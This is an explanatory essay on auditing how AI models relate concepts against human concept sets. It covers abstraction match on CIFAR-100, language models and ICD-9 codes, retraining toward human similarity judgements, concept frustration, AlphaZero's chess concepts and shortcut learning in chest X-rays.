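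Concept co-confusion measures how often a model hesitates between two particular concepts. For concepts with values vᵢ and wᵢ on input i, it is

C = Σᵢ H(vᵢ, wᵢ) / (N ln 2).

Values of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.47. High scores are most interesting for pairs far apart in the graph. But uncertainty about just one of the concepts also raises the score. In the second photograph, "shark" scores 0.43 even when paired with a class with zero probability. If the model is often unsure about a concept, that concept will therefore seem to be confused with everything, so an auditor should compare each pair's score with the same concepts' scores with other partners.

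The third measure, subgraph preference, is the share of inputs on which the highest value in one part of the graph exceeds the highest value in another. It suits language models, which can answer at several levels, for instance with "painter" or "artist".

An auditor can compute all three measures without knowing any correct answers. Interpreting them is harder, because output probabilities are only a proxy for internal representations. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be uncertain because it had too little training data or because the image is ambiguous, but argue that either way the uncertainty reflects the boundaries the model has learned. They make an exception for cases such as an image with several objects in it, which they expect to matter less over a whole dataset. However, using a whole dataset won't remove the effect if the same objects regularly appear together.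 If most photographs of horses include a rider, a model could repeatedly divide its probability between "horse" and "man" without representing the two as similar.

A bigger gap is that abstraction match can't help an auditor understand confident errors. If a model is certain that a shark is a dolphin, there is no uncertainty to explain using the graph.

### Trees, people and two kinds of vehicle

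Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small image classifier with 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. On photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the classifier's uncertainty disappeared when those five classes were grouped as "people". The result for trees was similar. In an earlier version of the study, 76% of the errors on trees disappeared when any tree label counted as correct.

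The model made half of its mistakes on photographs where it spread its probability over at least four groups, which were almost a quarter of the total. It settled on a single class or a single group for nearly half of the photographs, and made only 18% of its mistakes on these.

The model was wrong on 32.3% of all photographs, so it must have been wrong on about two-thirds of those where its probabilities were spread over four or more groups, and on only about one in eight of those where they were concentrated in one. This suggests that an auditor without labels could use the spread to decide which photographs to check first. However, widely spread probabilities are a warning sign in most classifiers, even without a concept graph, and the figures don't show how much the graph adds. Even among the 18%, some mistakes may be serious, because a model can give a high probability to the wrong group.

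The graph explained little of the uncertainty about "vehicles 2". CIFAR-100 puts five classes in each group, so it splits vehicles arbitrarily into two groups. "Vehicles 1" has bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains, and "vehicles 2" has lawnmowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. Confusing a bus with a streetcar therefore conflicts with the graph, while confusing a lawnmower with a rocket agrees with it.

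Sharks are a harder case because the graph's biology is correct. Suppose an auditor who cares only about appearance replaces the biological groups with one for large ocean animals. The share of entropy removed for the shark photograph rises from 28% to 100%, although the model hasn't changed. The new graph may well be better for that purpose, but an auditor who redraws the graph whenever the model doesn't match it will always end up with a match. Any change to the graph therefore needs a reason independent of the model, such as the five-class rule or a stated purpose for which biology is irrelevant.

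### Lawyers, painters and artists

For language models, the graph came from WordNet. Boggust and colleagues tested five older models (versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) on sentences about people's occupations, people's birthplaces and where places are located. Each sentence came from an existing benchmark with one specific and one general answer, such as "Alberta" and "Canada" for "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in ___". For occupations, they used WordNet to expand the two possible answers to more than 1,500 concepts on nine levels.

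| How often BERT-large preferred | Occupation | Location | Birthplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one specific answer to the one general answer | 72% | 42% | 57% |
| Any specific answer to any general answer | 82% | 97% | >99% |
| A correct answer at any level to any other word for the task | 1% | 27% | 26% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that comparing a single pair of answers had hidden a strong preference for specific answers. They are probably right, but the size of the change is hard to interpret. Subgraph preference compares the highest probability in each set, so a larger set has more chances to contain a likely word. This also makes the last row look worse, because it compares a few correct words with every other word for the task. The specific set can also include wrong answers. For example, a town in Alberta counts as more specific than "Alberta", even if the resort is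 not in that town.

Three researchers who work on language models then explored the results. One model had classified someone called Push Button as a photographer when the expected answer was "composer". An ordinary benchmark would count this as wrong, but the model had put all of its probability on kinds of artist. One researcher suggested that a model could output the most specific concept whose summed probability passes some threshold, which here would be "artist".

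The researchers also looked for pairs of occupations that the model confused but WordNet doesn't connect. They were not surprised by journalists and photographers, since the two jobs often go together, but they did not expect lawyers and painters, and suspected an accidental association in the training data. A simpler explanation is possible. When a model has no information about a person, it may give a little probability to many common occupations, so "lawyer" and "painter" would appear together on many sentences even if the model had learned no relation between them. An auditor could test this by asking about the occupations themselves, with sentences like those Cao and colleagues used for is-a relations.

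WordNet also omits many small towns, and a concept that is missing from the graph altogether creates a separate problem.

### Disease codes

In the third study, Boggust and colleagues checked training labels directly, without using a model. Hospitals label patients' notes with codes for diseases and procedures, and developers use a collection of these notes, MIMIC-III, to train software to assign the codes. The concept graph was ICD-9, the ninth revision of the World Health Organization's disease classification, which has 21,116 concepts on seven levels.

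For each of 3,372 notes, they gave every attached code a value of 1 and added the values up through the concept graph. Co-confusion here measures how often two codes appear on the same note, which need not involve confusion, since a patient can have two illnesses. Four experts examined the results: two professional coders and two people who manage the use of the classification at national health organisations.

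The experts expected some of the pairs, such as diabetes and high blood pressure. They were more worried about codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, which often appeared together. For example, notes labelled with "other metabolic and immunity disorders" often also had "other and unspecified anaemias". The coders said good practice is to ask the doctor for more detail. A model trained on these notes could learn to use the vague codes too often, and an accuracy test on the same dataset would score it higher for doing so.

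Hospitals may overuse a catch-all code because they label carelessly or because the classification has no category for a common illness. Boggust and colleagues point out that the WHO made the codes more specific in the next revision, ICD-10. An earlier version of their paper describes a second match between coding practice and a change in ICD-10. ICD-9 has supplementary codes for circumstances other than a disease or injury. Under its guidance, hospitals were supposed to use these separately from disease codes, but the notes often had both. ICD-10 moved the supplementary codes into the main hierarchy.

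These matches are good evidence that a conflict can reveal a defect in the human graph, but weaker evidence that an auditor would have recognised the defect at the time, because the researchers already knew about the revision. The counts alone fit both explanations, so an auditor would have to read some of the notes to tell them apart. If a note describes a specific illness that has its own code, the coder chose badly. If it describes one that has no code, the classification is incomplete. If the note is vague, the problem began with the doctor.

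The seven experts in the language and medical studies each took part in one interview of 30 to 60 minutes, and Boggust and colleagues did not compare their method with any other. The interviews show that experts can use the method to find plausible faults, but not that they find more faults, or find them faster, than with other methods.

### Training towards human similarity judgements

If the fault is in the model, developers can try to retrain it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, retrained models using people's judgements of similarity instead of a written graph. In their main test, a person sees three images and picks the odd one out, leaving the two most similar. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people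 pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture.

This test reads relations from activations. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their activation vectors, and the model's choice is the image left over from the most similar pair. Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained models in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and fitted a linear map x′ = Wx + b to its activations x so that its choices matched people's. The data were 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people among images of 1,854 objects, a collection called THINGS.
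2. They used this adjusted model, the teacher, to judge 10 million new sets of three images.
3. They trained other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

The students could not learn directly from the human data because, as Lampinen and Greff explain, powerful models overfit such a small set of images and forget many of their earlier skills. Each student minimised

loss = KL(teacher, student) + λ‖θ − θ*‖².

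The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities for the three possible pairs are from the teacher's. The second term penalises changes from the student's original weights θ*, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

The table shows how often the models' choices matched people's on THINGS. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people's inconsistency limits agreement to about 66.7%. ViT-L is an image classifier, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

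| Agreement with people (%) | ViT-L | DINOv2 | SigLIP (smaller version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 34.8 | 51.2 | 43.2 |
| With a linear map fitted to human choices | 44.4 | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained to copy the teacher before its adjustment | 49.3 | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| Trained to copy the adjusted teacher | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.5 |

For SigLIP, a linear map achieves nearly all of the improvement without changing the model. The same kind of map raised its correlation with human judgements on another dataset from 0.28 to 0.74. Much of the human structure was therefore already in the activations, but the plain dot product did not capture it. An auditor who relied on the dot product would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked this structure. ViT-L needed much more retraining. About half of its gain came from copying the teacher as it was before the adjustment, so that half did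 not depend on the human choices in THINGS.

ViT-L also shows how much an auditor can miss by testing only whether a model separates its classes. Before retraining, ViT-L agreed with people 93.7% of the time when two of the three images came from the same class and one from another. It had learned the boundaries between its classes very well, but its activations showed little sign of how people relate those classes.

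Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people to test broad and fine distinctions separately. On comparisons between very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57% of the time and the retrained models 66 to 69%, compared with 62% for individual people. The retrained models tended to be less certain about the comparisons that took people longer.

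The training also improved performance on ordinary tasks. When the models learned each category from one labelled image, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

One change is directly relevant to the shark example. ViT-B, an image classifier, originally placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. After retraining, it placed them closer to other animals, which helps when a single picture of a lizard is the only example of "animal". Grouping by appearance may be a reasonable response to the training images, but it is a disadvantage if the model later has to use broader categories.

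### Could the training remove something useful?

A model can lose useful structure in this kind of training. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that fitting a model's representations to human judgements alone can make it worse at other tasks. Adding a term that keeps each image near its original neighbours avoided this, and performance often improved. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a similar safeguard when fitting the teacher's linear map, and another when training the students, where they penalise changes to the weights.

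Their results on fine distinctions are mostly reassuring. None of the seven retrained models had a lower average correlation than before with people's ratings of similarity within single categories, such as fruits or cars. DINOv1, which had the highest correlation at the start, went from 0.474 to 0.475. However, if a model had learned a useful relation that people don't perceive, retraining could weaken it without affecting any comparison with human judgements. Tests on other tasks might reveal the loss, and 8 of the 40 one-image comparisons did not improve, but those tasks also cover only what somebody thought to measure.

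High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a model has learned fine distinctions either. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained to sort images into just 2 to 64 broad classes. They matched the human similarity judgements in THINGS better than any other network in the comparison, although nobody had trained them to distinguish dog breeds. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds that how easily people can interpret a vision model's features depends more on whether the model organises them around broad human categories than on whether it matches people's perception of fine visual detail.

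The kind of similarity also affects whether agreement with people trades off against accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation usually improve classification but make models match human perception less well. That study used people's ratings of distorted images, which depend on low-level visual quality. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained on similarity between objects, and found that agreement with people and accuracy mostly rose together.

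Even for objects, there is no single human reference to compare a model with. Many people would probably pick the cow as the odd one out from a shark, a dolphin and a cow, although the dolphin and the cow are both mammals. Training on such choices would move a model further from the biological graph that Boggust and colleagues used. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that similarity judgements contain contradictions and may vary between individuals and cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

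Retraining also makes later audits harder. Once developers train a model to match human similarity judgements, its agreement with those judgements is no longer independent evidence that it has learned sound relations. The retrained models became much more like one another, whatever their original training. Comparing two models helps an auditor most when they make different mistakes, and models trained to match the same teacher may share its errors. Developers who retrain a model this way should keep the original, so that an auditor can examine the concepts whose relations changed most and check whether the change corrected a mistake or removed a relation the model had right.

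## Concept frustration when the human concept set is incomplete

A human reference can group concepts badly, as CIFAR-100 does with its two vehicle groups. It can also be right about everything it contains and still lack a concept that the model has learned. The March 2026 paper that introduced "concept frustration" illustrates this with a navigator who has only two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface the two distances always add up to about 20,000 km, so the navigator expects one to grow whenever the other shrinks. The navigator has no concept of depth, and so doesn't expect that a traveller could get closer to both poles at once by going underground. At the equator each pole is 10,000 km away, but halfway to the centre of the Earth, measured along a sphere at that depth, each is only 5,000 km away.

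### Signs that don't fit together

Let s(i, j) be the similarity of two concepts, positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Two known concepts i and j and an unlabelled direction u in a model's activations are frustrated when

sign s(i, j) ≠ sign [s(i, u) × s(j, u)].

One would expect the two known concepts to rise together if u rises with both or falls with both, and to move in opposite directions if u rises with one and falls with the other. The navigator's concepts don't follow this pattern, and neither do those in two experiments described below.

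| Known pair | Third concept | Sign for the pair | Product of the other two signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to North Pole, distance to South Pole | Depth | − | (−)(−) = + |
| Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | Intensity of sentiment | − | (+)(+) = + |
| White upperparts, gull-like shape | Solid wing pattern | + | (+)(−) = − |

The term comes from the physics of magnets. If three atoms sit on a triangle and each can point only up or down, they can't all point opposite to one another. Concepts aren't limited to two positions, so three of them can all oppose one another to some degree. *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?* gives the example of breaking a stick at random into three pieces. A longer first piece leaves less for the other two, and every pair of pieces has a correlation of −1/2, the lowest value that three equal correlations can take.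 Laurence, Wang and Barone (2008), in *Geometric properties of multivariate correlation in de Finetti’s approach to insurance theory*, trace this limit to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 treated correlations as the cosines of angles between arrows. Three arrows can't all be more than 120 degrees apart, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2.

Frustration is therefore a conflict with an expectation, not with logic. A model that breaks the negation rule must be wrong somewhere, but a model that has learned three mutually opposed concepts may be correct. The expectation is reliable only when the links to the third concept are strong. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the rule that two correlations determine the sign of the third only if their squares add up to more than 1. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 meet this condition (their squares sum to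 1.13), but 0.6 and 0.5 don't (0.61).

### Reading the two sets of concepts

The known concepts come from a concept bottleneck model, which Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle?*, define as one that predicts through intermediate concepts, ideally ones that people understand. To tell a gull from a tern, for example, it first estimates how white the bird's upperparts are and how gull-like its shape is, and then classifies the bird from those estimates alone. The version in these experiments takes an activation vector a from another model and computes

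ĉ = Qa and p = σ(w · ĉ + b),

where ĉ holds the estimated concepts and p is the probability of one of the two classes. Each row of Q is the direction for one known concept. Training reduces errors on the concepts and errors on the task at the same time.

The unlabelled concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total weight placed on the directions, which keeps most weights at zero for any given input. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports that research on sparse autoencoders and research on models trained with labelled concepts had split into largely separate traditions.

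An ordinary dot product between two directions counts every difference equally, including differences that don't matter for the task. The researchers therefore trained a third network, a small classifier that does the task straight from the activations, and used it to weight the comparison:

weighted similarity of u and v ∝ average of p(1 − p)(u · g)(v · g)

Here p is the classifier's probability for an input, and g is the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise the classifier's score fastest. Two concepts count as similar if moving along either one would push the classifier towards the same answer. For example, the directions (1, 2) and (1, −1) have a dot product of −1, but if the classifier uses only the first coordinate, their weighted similarity is positive. The average covers only inputs where the classifier is fairly unsure. The frustration score for a known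 pair uses the dictionary direction that conflicts most with that pair.

### A round Earth and a flat one

To test the score, the researchers simulated the navigator's world in two forms, a globe and a flat disc with ground beneath it. Going down brings the traveller closer to both poles on the globe but changes neither distance on the disc. The task was to predict whether a location was near treasure buried on the equator. The activations were noisy mixtures of depth and the distances to the two poles, and the bottleneck model had labels only for the distances.

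Over 50 simulations of each world, the weighted score averaged 0.198 on the globe and 0.126 on the disc (p = 0.006). The unweighted score was 0.045 on the globe and 0.049 on the disc, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.118).

The weighted measure separated the two worlds, but an auditor has only one world to look at. The disc scored 0.126 even though depth there has no link to either distance, so a fairly high score can occur without the hidden conflict. Picking the most frustrating of 60 dictionary directions probably contributes to this, since some will conflict with the known pair by chance. The researchers also tried five definitions of "fairly unsure" and kept the one that separated the worlds best. The globe scored higher under all five, but selecting the best one makes the reported p-value somewhat too low.

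The simulated globe also differs from the navigator's story. The correlations in this table result from how the researchers placed locations, spreading depth evenly down to a chosen limit.

| Deepest location | The two distances | Each distance with depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway to the centre | −0.68 | −0.40 |
| The centre | +0.14 | −0.75 |

If travellers go no deeper than halfway, all three correlations are negative and the triple is frustrated. But the simulation used the full range of depths down to the centre. Over that range, both distances depend so strongly on depth that they must be positively correlated with each other, so the triple is not frustrated. The score compares learned directions instead of raw correlations, so it may still have detected something about depth, but it can't have detected three negative correlations across the whole dataset.

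Depth was not really missing on the globe either, because the two distances always add up to half the circumference at the traveller's depth. A navigator who suspected the Earth was round could calculate the depth from them. On the disc, the distances contain no information about depth. This may be why the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate on the globe (82.4%) than on the disc (81.1%).

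### Hidden concepts and accuracy

The researchers also derived a formula for the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from the known concepts alone. It applies to a simplified setting in which all concepts follow bell curves and a weighted sum of them, plus noise, decides the answer:

best accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S/R)

S is the part of the sum's variance that the known concepts can predict, and R is the rest. If the two are equal, the best accuracy is 75%. Correlations between known and hidden concepts change S in two ways. They let the known concepts stand in for part of the hidden ones, which can only increase S. They can also reinforce or cancel the known concepts' own contribution, and the researchers expect frustration to reduce accuracy mainly by cancelling it.

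They then simulated 600 datasets with 50 concepts each, of which 10 to 40 were known. The hidden concepts were independent of the known ones, consistent with their correlations, or in conflict with those correlations.

| Hidden concepts | Bottleneck accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 78.3% | 93.5% | 0.016 |
| Consistent | 71.8% | 93.6% | 0.028 |
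| Frustrated | 69.9% | 93.6% | 0.037 |

The bottleneck model did worse on the frustrated datasets, but a black-box classifier with access to all the activations did not. However, most of the bottleneck model's drop in accuracy already appears when the hidden concepts fit the known ones, and the formula doesn't explain the rest. The cancelling effect didn't differ reliably between the consistent and frustrated datasets (p = 0.74), and the helpful effect was typically larger in the frustrated ones, so the best possible accuracy should usually have been higher under frustration. The trained models evidently fell short of that accuracy, and they also estimated the known concepts much less accurately on the frustrated datasets. This may be because the method for creating frustration makes the hidden concepts vary more, which could obscure the known ones in the activations.

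The weighted scores in this simulation are also hard to interpret. When a weighted sum decides the answer, the ideal classifier's g points in the same direction for every input, and only its length varies. Each concept then pushes the answer either towards "yes" or towards "no", so the signs of the three similarities are always consistent. An ideal classifier would therefore have a frustration score of zero in all three conditions, and the positive scores must come from differences between the trained classifier and the ideal one.

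A benchmark with invented robots shows more clearly how an incomplete concept list reduces accuracy. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) had models sort robots into two types, partly by whether their feet were pointy or flat. The training images covered six of ten foot shapes, and the concept list named those six shapes instead of "pointy" and "flat". Even after the experimenters corrected the bottleneck model's predictions for every listed concept, it correctly classified only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. With the right concepts on the list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

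Some designs let extra information from the image bypass the listed concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three such designs. With the incomplete list, none did better than a black box, even after perfect corrections. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a channel of 20 unnamed numbers and tests it on bird photographs with the concept list cut from 112 to 22. A channel like this may recover accuracy, but an auditor still has to work out what the numbers represent.

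### Sarcastic headlines, gulls and terns

The researchers then used real data for two tasks, detecting sarcasm in about 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in 887 photographs. They took activations from DeBERTa, a language model, and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. For each task, they trained one bottleneck model on two known concepts and another on all three concepts in the frustrated triple. Both scores measure the frustration of the original pair.

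| Measure | Headlines, two concepts | Headlines, three | Birds, two concepts | Birds, three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 72.8% | 80.5% | 63.9% | 75.5% |
| Weighted score | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.006 |
| Unweighted score | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.0072 | 0.0070 |

Adding the missing concept cut the average weighted score by about 90% in both tasks and left the unweighted score roughly unchanged. The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest, because each comparison uses ten overlapping splits of one dataset. The p-value was 0.0488 both times, the largest value below 0.05 that this test can give with ten pairs. For the headlines, the typical drop was only about 0.003, so a few splits with very high scores account for most of the change in the average. The gains in accuracy just missed significance (p = 0.058 and 0.097).

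Neither experiment included a comparison with a third concept that was equally useful but not frustrated, so the drop may happen whenever a bottleneck model gets another useful concept.

The addition changed only the bottleneck model, which the auditor builds to represent the human concepts. DeBERTa, CLIP and the sparse autoencoders stayed the same. The researchers conclude that leaving out a concept distorts how the bottleneck model represents the others. For instance, when the model had no concept for intensity, its direction for positive sentiment may have encoded some of that information because it helped with the task.

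Skirzyński and colleagues observed this kind of leakage in their robots. When software had labelled the concepts, replacing the bottleneck model's estimates with the true values lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, because the model had been relying on extra information in its estimates. A high frustration score may therefore arise because the auditor's instrument has added information to a human concept beyond its meaning, even when nothing is wrong with the audited model.

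### A missing concept or a spurious cue

In the headline data, every sarcastic headline comes from The Onion, a satirical site, and every other headline comes from HuffPost (Misra, 2022, *News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection*). This gives a classifier a shortcut, because it can do the task perfectly by recognising the publisher's style without learning anything about sarcasm.

That cue could produce the same signal as a real missing concept. Suppose The Onion used more emotional language, both positive and negative. Its style would then correlate positively with both sentiment concepts, which correlate negatively with each other. The signs are the same as for intensity of sentiment, so the triple is frustrated. Weighting by the task would make the problem worse, because it gives most weight to whatever the classifier relies on, which here is the publisher's style. If the auditor then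 added "written in The Onion's style" to the known concepts, accuracy would rise and the frustration would probably fall, as they did for intensity.

The researchers offer no test to distinguish the two cases. In both real tasks, they chose the third concept themselves and checked that it was associated with the right answer. The publisher's style would easily pass that check. Their method shows that omitting a known concept can leave a trace, but an auditor starts with a trace and has to identify an unknown concept from it.

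The first difficulty is that the trace may depend on the sparse autoencoder's random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared large sparse autoencoders that differed only in these values and found that, in one case, just 30% of the directions were shared. Autoencoders with the sparsity penalty described above were more stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report that the directions that reappear carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare superficial patterns. An auditor should therefore train several autoencoders and check that a similar frustrating direction turns up in each. This would remove many accidental findings, but a publisher's style would probably survive the check because it runs through the whole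 dataset.

The auditor also has to work out what a surviving direction means. MIT News describes a method in which a sparse autoencoder extracts concepts from a trained model, and a language model that can also process images describes each one in plain language. A description such as "dry, mock-serious headline" could fit either sarcasm or The Onion's house style, so the auditor would need data in which the two occur separately, such as sarcastic headlines from other publishers and serious ones written in The Onion's style. If the direction tracks sarcasm, it is a good candidate for the human list. But if it tracks the style, the frustration has exposed a fault in the training data, and adding the concept to the list would wrongly treat that fault as knowledge.

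## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the risk of flagging a truth as an error

A conflict with human concepts can also mean that a model has learned something people don't know. AlphaZero is a good place to look for such knowledge because it became far stronger than any person without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human games lack. They tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

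### From lines of play to concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In each position the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice and that it corresponds to a direction v in the activations. They looked for the v with the smallest total size (the sum of its absolute values) that satisfies

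v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the activation vector t steps into the chosen line and zₜ⁻ the one t steps into a rejected line. Keeping v small sets most of its entries to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as it stands, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin.

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers. Along the chosen line they are (2, 5) then (3, 4), and along the rejected line (1, 5) then (1, 6). The direction (1, 0) scores the chosen line higher at both steps, by 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. The direction (0, 1) ties at the first step and scores the rejected line higher at the second, by 6 to 4. Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident. They reversed the inequality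 for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

The researchers chose from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The stronger version therefore probably learned the concepts behind its choices in these positions late in training.

This procedure needs no labels, but it takes AlphaZero's preferences as given. If the search consistently overrated some type of position, the method could extract that mistake as a concept.

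### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the directions were familiar or specific to a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn them. For each concept, they collected positions that fit it. They then chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

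After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students played a concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the concept examples also improved play in random positions more, so part of their benefit may come from being better training examples in general.

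The novelty filter compared each concept with positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues rebuilt the concept's vector from the main directions in each set of positions and computed

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

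AlphaZero's games contained more variety than human games by this measure. In one late layer, positions from its games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while positions from human games spanned 7,857. But this novelty doesn't imply quality, since a weak engine that played strange moves might also reach positions that grandmasters avoid.

A poor match with human concepts is also weak evidence of a fault. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers, which account for its stronger play, did so with only 50 to 65% accuracy. The deeper layers may have replaced the human concepts with better ones, or they may hold the same information in a form that the measurement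 missed.

### Four grandmasters and a queen sacrifice

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
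| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because each change is a whole number of puzzles, and 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure.

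The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than the strength of the moves.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan breaks a human principle. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5 and retreats it to e3 only after Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, though players usually value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at three each. White stands better after the trade because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

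An auditor who treated "don't trade a queen for two minor pieces" as a fixed relation would flag the sacrifice in both versions and be wrong about one. The principle generally holds, but it has an exception that depends on a single pawn. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues tried to explain the concept by fitting a graph that linked it to concepts people had already named. The graph linked the concept positively to gaining space on the board, which fits the plans in the puzzles. They concede that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. A human concept graph can therefore contain every concept a model uses and still lack a correct relation between them.

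### Tests for an unexpected relation

The study suggests that before calling an unexpected relation an error, an auditor can test whether it predicts outcomes, whether another learner can use it, and whether it passes an independent check.

In chess, outcomes are easy to observe. An auditor can play out the queen sacrifice with and without the pawn on h6 and see who wins. In other subjects, the auditor would need new cases whose outcomes will become known.

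Teaching the relation to another learner helps rule out noise, since a direction that fits one position by accident shouldn't improve play in others. But it doesn't show that the relation is true, because the student networks learned to copy AlphaZero and would have copied a consistent mistake just as well.

To check a model independently, the auditor needs a judge that doesn't share its errors. Leela's developers modelled it on AlphaZero, so it would be a less independent judge of AlphaZero's plans than Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues found serious misjudgements in both Leela and Stockfish, so agreement between the two is good evidence for a plan but not proof.

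A shortcut can pass the first two tests. John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images came from patients with pneumonia. On new images from the same two institutions, the network ranked an image with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. On images from Indiana, it did so 82% of the time.

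Ranking the images only by where they came from would have scored 86% on the first test, and networks could identify the source almost perfectly. The link between hospital and pneumonia was real in the training data, and any network trained on that data could have learned it, but it was useless in Indiana. An auditor who compared the link with medical knowledge would have been right to flag it, despite how well it predicted.

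| Unexpected relation | Predicts outcomes on similar data | Another learner can pick it up | Predicts outcomes elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A truth people missed | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A shortcut | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stable error | No | Yes | No |

The last column separates the truth from the shortcut if the new data break the link between the suspected cue and the outcome. A third hospital with the same imbalance would not have exposed the problem. Some true relations also hold only in some places, because diseases and their causes differ between them, so the auditor should explain a failure elsewhere before rejecting the relation. Chess largely avoids this difficulty because its rules are the same everywhere, so AlphaZero is an unusually easy case.

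### When one model disagrees with the rest

When outcomes are unavailable, an auditor might use other models' answers to judge whether a model is wrong. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents *AuditDM*, a system that does this for models that answer questions about images. It trains one model to write questions and alter images so that a target model's answer differs from the consensus of several others. Liu and colleagues treat the consensus as correct because they assume the target is rarely right when all the others are wrong.

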